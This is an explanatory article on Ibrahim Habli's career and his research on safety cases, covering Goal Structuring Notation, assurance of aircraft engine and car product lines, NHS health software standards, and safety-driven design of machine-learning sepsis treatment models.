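# Ibrahim Habli: his career and work on the safety of software and AI

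## Who Ibrahim Habli is, and what a safety case is

Ibrahim Habli is a computer scientist and Professor of Safety-Critical Systems at the University of York in England. A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people, or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft engine controllers and hospital software that calculates drug doses. Habli's field is assurance, the work of giving others justified confidence that a system has a property such as safety. He started with conventional software in aerospace and cars, moved into healthcare, and now works mainly on AI.

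Besides the chair, Habli holds two posts at York. He is Research Director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, and he directs SAINTS, a government-funded centre that trains doctoral researchers in AI safety. The university's staff page, *Prof Ibrahim Habli*, lists both posts. He was still at York in autumn 2026, when the university named him as the contact for applicants to research jobs in safe AI. The Centre's overall director is John McDermid, who was running safety research at York long before Habli arrived. The university's *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council* (2026) lists McDermid's other posts.

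### Career

Habli wanted to be an economist. In the University of York's interview *Professor Ibrahim Habli*, he recalls applying late for his first degree and ending up in computer science. He knew nothing about the subject, and when he was given his first programming exercise he had no idea how to use the computer, but a good lecturer won him over. Asked how he came to work on safety, he answers "By accident!" The accident seems to have been computing more than safety, since he then says he took up safety because York was already known for it.

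Habli's BSc was from the American University of Beirut, according to Academic Jobs' profile *Rate My Professor Ibrahim Habli*. He spent much of his time there in the philosophy department, according to the University of York's feature *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, and has since written regularly with philosophers and lawyers. His idea of harm is also broader than the textbook one. It includes "societal or moral harms" such as bias and discrimination, which many safety engineers would consider outside their field.

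Habli first worked in industry on geographic information systems (software for storing and mapping where things like pipes and cables are) for utility companies. He then took an MSc in software engineering at York, with distinction, and joined the Rolls-Royce University Technology Centre, a research group that the engine maker supports at the university. His 2009 PhD was on the safety of families of related products.

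His academic posts after that reflected the industries he was working with. From 2010 to 2012 he led an MSc in gas turbine control, funded by Rolls-Royce. In 2015 the Royal Academy of Engineering gave him an Industrial Fellowship to work with the NHS. From 2016 to 2018 he led an MSc in safety-critical systems for the car industry, funded by Jaguar Land Rover, and helped to run a distance-learning PhD. He then chaired graduate research studies in the computer science department (2019–2021) and served as its deputy head and director of research (2021–2024). During these years he also sat on standards committees, including those of the British Standards Institution and MISRA, which publishes software guidelines for the motor industry.

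Habli most likely became a professor in 2022. In November 2021, the University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021) still described him as "Dr" and a Reader, the British rank just below professor. The university's *Events* listing for a conference in 2022 also calls him "Dr". The feature on AI in healthcare, which the Centre for Assuring Autonomy posted on 28 January 2023, calls him Professor throughout. The university's *Project team* page for the responsibility research uses "Professor" in the heading and "Reader" in the sentence underneath.

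### What a safety case is

Most of Habli's research concerns safety cases. A safety case is a document that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting matters because a drug pump that is safe on an intensive care ward, where a nurse can hear the alarm, may be dangerous in a patient's bedroom. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk. British law generally requires that risk to be as low as is reasonably practicable, meaning that whoever runs the system must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

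Habli says safety needs an argument as well as tests because it is an "open loop problem". Unlike a mathematical proof, a safety engineer's claim stays open to revision, because the world changes and people will use the system in ways nobody planned. Success is also hard to observe, since it consists of accidents that do not happen. A thousand hours of testing without a fault counts in a system's favour only if the tests resembled real use, the testers would have noticed a fault, and nobody has changed the software since. Someone has to state and defend those assumptions, and they do so in the safety case.

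In Britain, the nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, caught fire and spread radioactive material across the surrounding country. The authorities poured away milk from farms over about 500 square kilometres. Two years later Parliament passed a licensing law for nuclear sites and set up an inspectorate to apply it. The inspectors could not work from a rulebook, because reactors were new and their designs varied. They came to expect each operator to explain in writing what could go wrong at its plant and why its precautions were good enough.

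Other industries followed, usually after fatal accidents. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy two years later led to European rules. From 1984 these rules required the operators of Britain's most hazardous chemical sites to submit safety reports, which were in effect safety cases. The decisive accident came in July 1988, when fire and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that detailed regulations and compliance inspections had not made operators think systematically about major accidents on their own platforms. He recommended that every installation have a safety case, which the regulator would have to accept. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Railway safety cases became mandatory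 in 1994, as the government prepared to break up British Rail and needed a way to hold many separate companies to account.

Cullen was arguing against what engineers call prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator writes down what a product must have or what its makers must do, and an inspector checks for it. The *Titanic* is the standard example of its weakness. British rules of the time set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, but the highest category was 10,000 tons and over, which required sixteen. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, carried twenty, which was more than the law required but only enough for roughly half the people aboard. An owner who had to argue that everyone could get off the ship would have quickly noticed that there were too few lifeboats.

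Prescriptive rules still have advantages. They are easy to check, they apply equally to competitors, and for mature technology they reflect the lessons of many past accidents, so a new domestic plug doesn't need a safety argument of its own. Rules work badly where the technology is new, or where each product differs so much from the last that no rule-writer could have foreseen its dangers. Software is often in that position and AI nearly always is, which partly explains why the safety case, an approach from the nuclear industry of the 1950s, has found new uses. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which Habli co-wrote, sets out a method for software that learns from data. It treats justified confidence in the learning component as a core part of the safety case for the whole system. In practice the two approaches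 mix, and a safety case often includes compliance with a standard as one piece of evidence among several.

A safety case can miss hazards when its writers assume the system is safe, and this has cost lives. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss for the government, found in 2009 that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the job as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so they should look for ways in which it is not. She also noted that people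 had done little to measure whether safety cases reduce accidents, which matters for the work Habli has built on them.

Hospitals encounter a milder form of the same problem. Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford who works with Habli, told the University of York that when his hospital asks the makers of an autonomous system for their safety case, they say they will go away and get one. By then the design is finished, and someone has to explain a hazard that would have been easy to remove earlier.

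### Drawing the argument

Early safety cases were long prose documents, often running to several volumes, and a reader could find it hard to connect a claim in one chapter with its evidence in an appendix. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN users call a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the way the author breaks a claim into smaller ones. A circle refers to an item of evidence, and a box with rounded ends gives context. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to the context.

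Take an imaginary automatic level crossing, where a country road crosses a railway. Written out as an indented list, a small argument for it might run like this:

- **Goal 1:** The crossing is acceptably safe to operate.
  - **Context:** One track, trains at up to 100 km/h, light farm traffic. "Acceptably safe" means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
  - **Context:** The hazard log, a list of the dangerous states that the engineers have identified.
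  - **Strategy:** Argue over each hazard in the log.
    - **Goal 2:** The risk from barriers staying up as a train approaches is acceptably low.
      - **Evidence:** An analysis of which combinations of component failures could cause this, and how likely they are.
      - **Evidence:** Records of 5,000 train approaches during trials.
    - **Goal 3:** The risk from barriers trapping a vehicle on the track is acceptably low.
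      - **Evidence:** Test results for the obstacle detector.

Both entries in the log are hazards in the strict sense, meaning states of the system that could lead to harm. The collision is the accident. Engineers split the argument this way because they can design against a hazard, whereas "safety" in general is too vague to test.

The diagram lets a reviewer see and challenge every step in the argument. The reviewer might ask whether the 5,000 approaches were made with the software version now in use, or whether anyone tried the obstacle detector in snow. The most probing question is usually about the strategy, which works only if the hazard log is complete. Nothing in the diagram so far shows that it is, so a careful author would add a fourth goal claiming that the engineers had found all the significant hazards, with the record of how they looked for them as evidence.

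A safety case depends on its context. Suppose a school opens down the lane and children start ducking under the lowered barriers. Every test result in the argument is still true, but the top claim no longer follows, because the engineers made it about a quiet farm road. Someone has to notice the change and reopen the case. This is a small example of Habli's open loop, and much of the reason he and his colleagues have spent so much effort on keeping safety cases up to date after a system goes into service.

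GSN cannot check the reasoning. Whether Goals 2 and 3 support Goal 1 is a human judgement, and a tidy diagram can contain a bad argument as easily as an untidy report can, and may even make it look more polished. It is reasonable to claim only that the notation makes a flaw easier to find for a reader who is looking.

### Why York

GSN came out of York in the early 1990s. McDermid had been Professor of Software Engineering there since 1987, and York's safety research group, High Integrity Systems Engineering, has been running for "nearly four decades", according to the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026). When GSN appeared, Cullen's report had just made safety cases compulsory offshore, the Ministry of Defence was asking its suppliers for them, and aircraft makers were using software for jobs that mechanical and hydraulic parts used to do. Companies had to produce safety cases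 with very little guidance on what a good one looked like. McDermid had close ties to such companies, including Rolls-Royce, so his group could try its ideas on real systems.

Tim Kelly did most to turn the notation into a working method. His 1998 York doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, gave engineers a step-by-step procedure for building a GSN argument from the top claim down, and a way to trace which parts of it a design change would affect. He also introduced argument patterns, which are reusable templates with gaps to fill in for each new system. Removing the crossing and its particular hazards from the level crossing argument above would leave a simple pattern. Patterns let an engineer start from a form of argument that others have already examined, but they also make it easy to fill in the blanks without thinking, which is much the way the Nimrod's safety case went wrong.

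Adelard, a London consultancy, developed a rival notation in the same decade, and both are still in use. York also ran courses, and engineers who took them brought GSN back to their employers. The University of York now describes GSN as a de facto standard for constructing safety arguments in industry, which is a fair description even though York invented the notation. Engineers from a range of companies and universities agreed on a written standard for GSN in 2011 and have revised it since.

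Habli therefore joined a group that already had a notation, a method and a supply of industrial problems. He was soon writing papers with Kelly, who was on the staff. Kelly's patterns had dealt largely with one system at a time, but Rolls-Royce, like most manufacturers, sold families of systems.

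## Aircraft engines and cars: arguing the safety of product families

A product line is a family of related products built from shared parts, with set rules for how they may differ. Manufacturers like product lines because each new product costs less than a fresh design. The older shortcut, which engineers call "clone and own", is to copy the last product's software and alter it for the next customer. This saves less than it seems to because the company cannot reuse its test evidence or design reviews, as a speaker on engine controllers pointed out at INCOSE (2013), a symposium for systems engineers. Those tests and reviews covered the software before it was altered.

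Safety arguments are harder to reuse across a product family than parts are. Two engines may run almost the same software and still need different safety arguments, because one has an extra sensor or goes into a military aircraft with different rules on acceptable risk. Each independent yes-or-no option also doubles the number of possible products, so ten options give 1,024. A company that writes a new safety case for each product loses much of what it saved by reusing the design. If it copies the last safety case instead, it may include a claim that was true only of the last engine.

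Habli's PhD, "model-based assurance of safety-critical product lines", dealt with this problem. The models are structured descriptions of the product family. They set out the features a customer may choose, the environments the products may work in and the components that make them up. He wanted to link the safety argument to these models so that a design choice would also appear as a choice in the argument.

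The work began with aircraft engines. Kelly and McDermid wrote *Safety Case Patterns* at the Rolls-Royce centre at York, which Habli later joined, after noticing that engineers in the same field kept using the same arguments. A later paper, *Challenges of Establishing a Software Product Line for an Aerospace Engine Monitoring System* (2007), which Habli and Kelly wrote with I. Hopkins, examines the practical difficulties of turning engine monitoring software into a product line, including certification and configuration management (keeping track of which version of each part is in which product).

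### Optional parts of an argument

Habli and Kelly (2010) give the fullest account of the method in *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines*. They began with an ordinary safety argument about hazards, much like the one for the level crossing, and looked for places where switching to another member of the family could invalidate it. The description of the product and its surroundings changes, and the list of hazards and the size of each risk may change too. Two products may guard against the same hazard in different ways, and even where they share a precaution, one may implement it in hardware and the other in software.

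Habli and Kelly distinguish two reasons for an argument to vary. Intrinsic variation arises when engineers could defend the same claim about the same product in more than one way, for example by testing or by mathematical proof. Extrinsic variation comes from the product itself. If the customer chooses a different part, the argument has to change as well. Engineers may choose freely between intrinsic alternatives, but they must use the extrinsic alternative that matches the design, or the safety case will be wrong.

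To keep the two consistent, Habli and Kelly attach an octagonal note, called an obligation, to optional and alternative branches of the diagram. For extrinsic variation, the note identifies the design decision that determines whether the branch belongs. They restrict the blanks in a template in the same way. In one of their examples, a claim about a "monitoring component" may refer only to one of the two sensors in the family's design. An engineer who wants a third sensor has to change that design first.

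Their example of an optional branch is the thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. It must not deploy in the air. In 1991 a reverser did so on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died. In the example, every engine in the family depends on three checks:

- The electronic engine controller commands the isolation valve closed.
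- The controller and the airframe both command the directional control valve to its forward position.
- The aircraft commands a further set of locks, the tertiary locks, on.

Some airframe makers also want a throttle interlock, a device that restricts the movement of the thrust lever. This choice is variation point D22 in the design. In the safety argument, the claim about the interlock is connected by a line marked as optional, with an obligation that refers to D22. If the customer orders the interlock, the engineer includes the branch and supplies evidence for it. Otherwise the engineer leaves the branch out, and readers can trace the omission through D22 to the order.

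The failure rate must be no greater than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. A fleet flying three million hours a year would expect one such failure in about 330 years. The target applies with or without the interlock, so engineers cannot count on the interlock to reach it. Habli and Kelly state this as a design assumption without proving it. A real safety case would need to analyse how often the three core checks fail and especially whether a single fault could disable several of them at once.

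### Argument contracts

Optional branches work well for a small addition like the interlock. A larger choice can affect many parts of an argument, and someone then has to find and recheck them all. Bate and Kelly had already addressed this problem in aircraft electronics in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*. Manufacturers were moving to computers they could reconfigure cheaply, but they still wrote each safety case as a single block for one fixed configuration, which cancelled the benefit. Bate and Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules. Each module lists the claims it supports and what it needs from other modules.

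Habli and Kelly used separate modules for the parts of a safety argument that every product shares and the parts that vary. They linked these modules with an argument contract, a short piece of argument that records how one module supports a claim another relies on. Suppose a core module relies on the claim that a function can cope with faults. One product achieves this with duplicate components and another with a monitor that catches errors. The core module refers only to the contract, which records the choice between these methods. If the company later adds another method, engineers change the contract but not the core module.

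They tried this on a family of computers that control jet engines. The family allowed different interfaces to the aircraft, optional equipment for monitoring the engine's health, and two kinds of sensor for the temperature and pressure of the air entering the engine. With five interfaces, for example, these options alone would make 20 possible products.

The sensors are the most detailed example. With a passive sensor, the engine controller does all the processing, and the pressure reading reaches it through a dedicated pipe. A smart sensor can process its own signal, check itself for faults and send the result over the engine's data network. It is more reliable and saves weight, but it depends on a network that other equipment also uses.

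Habli and Kelly traced how this choice affects the argument about one hazard, overspeed. An engine that spins too fast can burst and throw fragments through its casing, and a wrong air reading could contribute to overspeed. The argument has the same outline for both sensors: the reading is sound, the processing is sound, and the value reaches the controller safely. Each of these claims has its own contract. To support the last claim, an engineer who has chosen passive sensors must argue that the piping has enough redundancy. With smart sensors, the engineer must argue instead that the network keeps its users from interfering with one another, but the higher-level overspeed argument does not change.

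The example shows that the method can represent a realistic design, but not that it saves money or prevents mistakes. Habli and Kelly based it partly on a control system from a 2002 York master's report and built the safety case themselves. The safety case covered six hazards, of which they published one. They gave no figures for the hours saved and did not compare their safety case with one that engineers had copied and edited in the usual way. A contract can also hide a dependence between modules. If a network fault could upset both the sensors and the overspeed protection, the two modules are not independent, and a neat boundary between them may make people less likely to notice.

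The method suits products whose variations engineers can trace and understand, as they usually can in aircraft and cars, where designers deliberately keep safety functions simple. Habli and Kelly advised against using it for "novel and complex applications in poorly understood domains", which would rule out much of the AI that Habli later worked on. They also warned that it is useful only to people who already understand the products and know how to write a safety case.

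Others at York and elsewhere continued the work. Another York doctoral thesis, *Trusted Product Lines* (Hutchesson, 2013), examined how to build families of aerospace software that regulators would approve. Hutchesson cited the need to cut cost and lead time as the motive. In 2015 Habli and Kelly helped a group led from Brazil develop a tool that generates the modules of a safety case from design models. The group used it on a product line of automotive hybrid braking systems, which combine an electric motor with friction brakes.

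### Cars

Car makers sell product families on a far larger scale than engine makers, but they adopted safety cases late. *Assurance of Automotive Safety* (Palin and Habli, 2010) noted that nobody had ever required the car industry to produce one. Car makers relied instead on complying with a large body of national and regional regulation. In the same year, Habli and Kelly worked with Roger Rivett of Jaguar Land Rover and I. Ibarra on a safety case for an air suspension system. *Model-Based Assurance for Justifying Automotive Functional Safety* (Habli, Ibarra et al., 2010) used models of the design to derive the system's safety requirements, then argued that those requirements dealt adequately with its hazards.

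Habli contributed to the British response to ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, which appeared in 2011. Companies would now need a safety case to comply, as Palin, Ward and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *ISO 26262 safety cases* just before the standard appeared. But the standard gave little practical help with writing a safety argument and did not explain how an assessor should judge one.

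Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, tried to fill that gap. Habli was the only academic among the nine authors, and the others worked for car makers, suppliers and consultancies. They observed that every system that complies with ISO 26262 shares the same outline argument. Engineers identify dangerous events, set a safety goal for each, design measures to meet the goal, and build and test the hardware and software. Repeating that outline adds little. The useful part is the reasoning that connects the steps for a particular car, and companies often failed to write it down.

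Birch and colleagues give the example of an electric car that accelerates without the driver's command while manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. ISO 26262 grades such an event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. The researchers judged that the injuries could be life-threatening but probably survivable, that the situation was moderately common, and that the driver would struggle to control the car. Those judgements put the event at level B on a scale from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development.

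They then set a safety goal that the car must not accelerate more than 1.5 metres per second squared beyond the driver's demand for longer than one second. At that limit the car would gain about 5 km/h of unwanted speed in a second. Birch and colleagues argue that this is safe enough because below the limit a driver can still slow down and stop before hitting anyone. Because they wrote this reasoning down, an assessor can challenge it, for instance by asking for trials with ordinary drivers.

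The design meets the safety goal by comparing signals at several points. Two independent sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and the controller checks one against the other. The controller also checks the turning force it requests from the motor against the pedal position. The power electronics then check the electricity going to the motor against the controller's request. If any check finds an error, the system limits its output to a fixed value low enough to stay within the goal.

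Birch and colleagues also described problems they had seen in practice. Car makers received long lists of requirements and test reports from suppliers, with little explanation of how these showed that the car was safe. Assessors spent a long time reading documents and interviewing engineers to recover reasoning that nobody had written down. Many safety cases concentrated on showing that the company had followed the process, and the worst were bulky documents that did little more than repeat the standard. Some used GSN diagrams where a table would have been clearer. Birch and colleagues knew the industry well, but they did not count how many projects had these faults or measure whether better arguments reduced them.

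A written argument also helps companies divide the work. The car maker can argue from the hazard down to the safety measures, and the supplier can continue from there to the hardware and software. This matters most when a supplier designs a part years before it has a customer and must guess what kind of car the part will go into. If the supplier records its guesses as assumptions in the argument, the eventual buyer can check them. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues later worked on reusable templates for arguments under the same standard. Their paper, *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, was a collaboration between McMaster University and a Toyota research company.

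Software updates have since made variation harder to manage. Manufacturers now send new software to cars over the air, but some owners don't install every update and others have poor connections, so two cars that left the factory identical may soon differ. A keynote speaker at SPLC (2025), a conference on product lines, described the result as product lines "in time and space", all of which need assuring. Habli and Kelly's method assumed that a company knew which options each product had at delivery.

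### Software standards

Habli and Kelly had complained since at least 2006 that safety cases concentrated on process. That year they wrote about how to balance evidence about a product with evidence about how its makers developed it. The issue is sharpest in software, where a standard may ask for stricter reviews and more thorough testing as the consequences of failure get worse. A company that follows every step can reasonably expect fewer mistakes, but it may still not have shown that its program will keep a thrust reverser closed. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, called this a "large inductive gap" and proposed to narrow it with an explicit argument about the software itself, explaining why the evidence is good enough for the level of risk.

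Habli's most prominent committee work was on DO-178C, the process-based guidance that aviation regulators use to judge the software in civil aircraft. According to the University of York, he served on the joint European and American committee for the document. It sets objectives for planning, reviewing and testing software, and more of them apply as the consequences of failure become more serious. DO-178C did not make safety arguments compulsory. It mentions the assurance case, a structured argument about safety or some other property, only as one way to justify an alternative to its usual methods. Committee documents rarely record who argued for what, so Habli's influence on the text is hard to judge. He also belonged to the group that standardised GSN and to MISRA's committee on safety cases, which were both closer to his views.

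Richard Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared assurance cases with prescriptive guidelines in a 2013 paper in *Safety Science*. They worked out how to build an assurance case for the software in an aircraft's wheel brakes, and how a developer would gain confidence in the same software by following the guidelines. They concluded that a good system of certification can include both. The guidelines specify what evidence to produce, while the argument in an assurance case sets out why that evidence supports the claim that the software is safe. They thought the argument was worth having even when a developer had followed the guidelines in full.

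That is a sensible conclusion, but the study can't show which approach produces safer software. It examined one example on paper, and was done by researchers from the university where GSN began. Airliner software has a very good safety record under prescriptive guidance, though nobody knows how much of that is due to the guidance and how much to cautious designers and backup systems. Still, anyone who wants to replace such guidance with arguments should have to explain what would improve.

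### Safety cases that change in service

Habli collaborated with NASA mostly through Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, contractors at the agency's Ames Research Center in California. Denney, Pai and Pohl thanked him in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (2011) for discussions. In *Perspectives on software safety case development for unmanned aircraft* (2012), Denney, Pai and Habli described their experience of building a safety case for a pilotless aircraft. Software generated part of the argument about the autopilot from mathematical proofs, and engineers supplied the rest. The three also looked for ways to quantify how much confidence a safety argument deserves.

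*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced their best-known idea, the dynamic safety case, with an example from aviation. An ordinary safety case goes out of date as people change how they use the system. Habli's slides for a talk on the subject, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, illustrate this with pages from a Boeing 757's handbook of emergency checklists, first as printed and then covered in pilots' handwritten notes.

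A dynamic safety case would take in data while the system is running and revise the argument to match. In a repeating cycle, engineers identify the weakest assumptions in the argument and choose measurements that would show whether each still holds. They monitor those measurements, analyse how the results affect their confidence in each claim, and change the argument, the system or both in response.

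Habli gives two examples of rules that software could apply. In the first, part of an argument for an aircraft assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density. If traffic exceeds that limit, the software removes the parts that depend on the assumption. In the second, if confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

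The rules are easy to write, but someone has to choose the limits. Removing part of an argument during a flight may also leave the main claim without enough support, and people then have to decide whether the aircraft can carry on. Habli's slides leave several questions open, including how to pick the assumptions most worth monitoring and how to combine confidence in many connected claims. A monitor also cannot measure a danger that nobody has thought of. Habli answers that accidents are rarely total surprises, and that warning signs usually exist but are hard to find or get low priority. That may be true of industries with long accident records, but it is less reassuring for a new technology, where nobody yet knows which signs to look for.

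*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with first presenting dynamic safety cases. In 2018, Habli and Kelly joined Radu Calinescu and others to apply a similar approach to software that reconfigures itself while running. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai connected safety measurements from operation to the risk model behind a safety case. Practical applications "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the method to robots that work alongside people.

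## Healthcare: from NHS software to AI at the bedside

Hospitals have tended to measure harm after it happens, using death rates and incident reports, whereas aircraft and car makers look for hazards before a product goes into service. Habli worked on this problem with Mark Sujan, a safety researcher then at Warwick Medical School. Sujan has written with him regularly since and joined the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in 2024. Through a 2015 fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Habli worked with NHS Digital, which ran national IT for the NHS in England and is now part of NHS England. The University of York describes the aim as finding "evidence-based means" of assuring that digital health systems are safe.

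In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Sujan, Habli and colleagues considered whether hospitals should copy other industries in using safety cases. In early 2011, specialists had reviewed their use in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Two other experts checked each review, and a workshop of people from industry and healthcare discussed the results. The reviews were quick and, as Sujan and colleagues acknowledge, may have missed material.

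They found that industries had adopted safety cases because writing down the reasoning about safety seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated. None had done so because of evidence that safety cases worked. A review of the British rules for hazardous chemical sites had found no direct evidence that the rules made accidents less likely.

Healthcare also had no agreed idea of acceptable risk. Each hospital team decided for itself which risks to tackle and how far to reduce them. Sujan and colleagues therefore suggested that hospitals should begin by using safety cases to set out their risks, including those they had not dealt with, rather than to prove to a regulator that they were safe. Hospitals would need regulators to promise that this honesty would not count against them.

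### The rules for health software

Software was the only part of English healthcare where safety cases were already compulsory. In 2004 the National Patient Safety Agency reported that the NHS's national IT programme had no formal risk assessment. Two safety standards followed in 2009, now known as DCB0129, which applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160, which applies to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that use their products. Both require an organisation to keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and appoint an experienced clinician as clinical safety officer. For example, a company selling prescribing software has to argue that its product is safe, and a hospital that buys it then has to argue that it is safe on its own wards, with its own staff and other computer systems.

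NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but the law only requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" them, according to its supporting information for the *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Parliament has since strengthened the law to allow such standards to be made binding, from July 2025 for organisations and from February 2026 for IT suppliers too. The current versions date from 2018 and do not use these powers, though the next ones probably will.

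NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in the first half of 2025. Every group wanted them to stay mandatory. The groups also said enforcement was too weak and the standards did not deal adequately with AI. A public consultation, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 as the next step towards revising the standards.

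### How the NHS applied them

In *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (2018), Habli, White and colleagues studied how people used the standards. They held three one-day workshops in February and March 2016 with 34 people who built, used or assessed health software. Five safety specialists at NHS Digital then reviewed the safety case reports for 20 systems, which handled tasks such as prescribing, maternity care and bed management.

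The study found that the standards had given everyone a common process and that clinicians were leading the work. But it also found that the evidence was too general and that hospitals gave the work too little money and support.

In examples from the workshops, some hazard logs listed technical faults such as "network unavailability" without explaining what would happen to a patient. Others had entries such as "wrong prescription", which could apply to any ward. Hospitals often used the manufacturer's list of hazards without adapting it. One clinician said that "if you ask 24 clinicians about e-prescribing you'll get 24 different answers", and this variation in practice made it difficult even to describe the system.

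People also made mistakes in estimating risk. Some confused the chance of a fault with the chance of harm. For example, an electronic prescription may often arrive late, but patients will rarely be harmed if the ward has a paper backup. Others started with the risk rating they expected and then looked for a severity and likelihood that would produce it. The most common way to control a risk was to train staff, although participants considered this a weak measure. Senior managers signed off systems, but their basis for doing so was often unclear.

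NHS Digital chose the participants and the reports, and two of the five authors worked there. They had some reason to think well of the standards, which makes their criticisms more convincing than their praise. The study did not test whether the standards reduced harm. Habli and colleagues cite an earlier review of 850 software incidents reported between 2005 and 2011, which found that 68% were hazardous and 3% were associated with harm to patients, including three deaths. Since hospitals under-report incidents, those figures can't show how common such harm is.

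### Sepsis: turning a hazard into a requirement

With conventional software, an engineer can usually find the rule that produced a bad result and change it. A machine learning model learns its rules from data, so engineers have to influence what it learns. Habli and his colleagues worked through this problem using the example of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs.

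Doctors treat sepsis with fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, with drugs called vasopressors that raise it. They disagree about the best balance between the two. In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that suggests doses of both every four hours. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a reward. It learned from past patients' records, and the reward depended on whether the patients were alive 90 days later.

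In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) tried to make a similar published model safer. Yan Jia, Habli and McDermid were at York, and Tom Lawton was the Bradford intensive care consultant. They first mapped how staff would use the model. A doctor would choose a dose, see the model's suggestion, and then make the final decision. This order would let researchers measure how much the model changed doctors' decisions.

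Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then examined how giving a vasopressor could go wrong. A nurse might give it late, for example, or at the wrong dose. They concentrated on one hazard, a sudden change of dose. The usual vasopressor wears off within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, while a sharp increase can disturb the heart's rhythm. They listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked drip line and data from the wrong patient. Five concerned the model's design or training.

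They derived requirements for the model from these causes. The main one was that sudden changes in its recommended doses should be "close to clinician practice". Others covered the information the model received, the reward, the penalties for hazardous behaviour, the tuning and the choice of patient records. To test the main requirement, they defined a large jump as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between one dose and the next, and counted how many of 2,160 patients would have had at least one large jump.

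| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large jump | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, from hospital records | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The original model did badly because it had no direct measure of how much the dose was changing. Jia and colleagues added one to its inputs. They also added a penalty to the quantity that the model tries to minimise in training:

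penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the size of any larger jump. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the model's other training objectives. With these two alterations, the number of patients with a large jump fell by about 78%.

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified model met the requirement. That is generous, since its rate was still nearly three times that of the clinicians, and the requirement gave no figure for "close to". The threshold also treats some dose changes differently when a patient would hardly notice the difference between them. The model chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to the top level incurs the penalty, but a jump from 0.04 to the top level is 0.746, which falls just short of it. An assessor can raise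 both points because the requirement, threshold and results are all public.

Habli also co-authored *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which applied the same thinking to the AI Clinician itself. The team used AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine learning, and defined four kinds of dangerous decision. One was giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high, which could cause bleeding or a stroke. To make this testable, they defined high pressure as an average above 95 millimetres of mercury and the maximum dose as more than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Blood pressure was high at about 119,000 of the 984,000 decision points in the records, and doctors had given the maximum dose at 2.5% of those.

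The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, a figure chosen by trial and error. Doctors had made one of the four kinds of dangerous decision at 21,489 points in the data. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

The improvement is modest because a penalty only discourages a decision without forbidding it. A separate check could block the advice, but some patients need unusually high blood pressure, for instance after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain. Doctors probably made some of their "dangerous" decisions deliberately for reasons like this. Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether patients would have done better on the safer advice.

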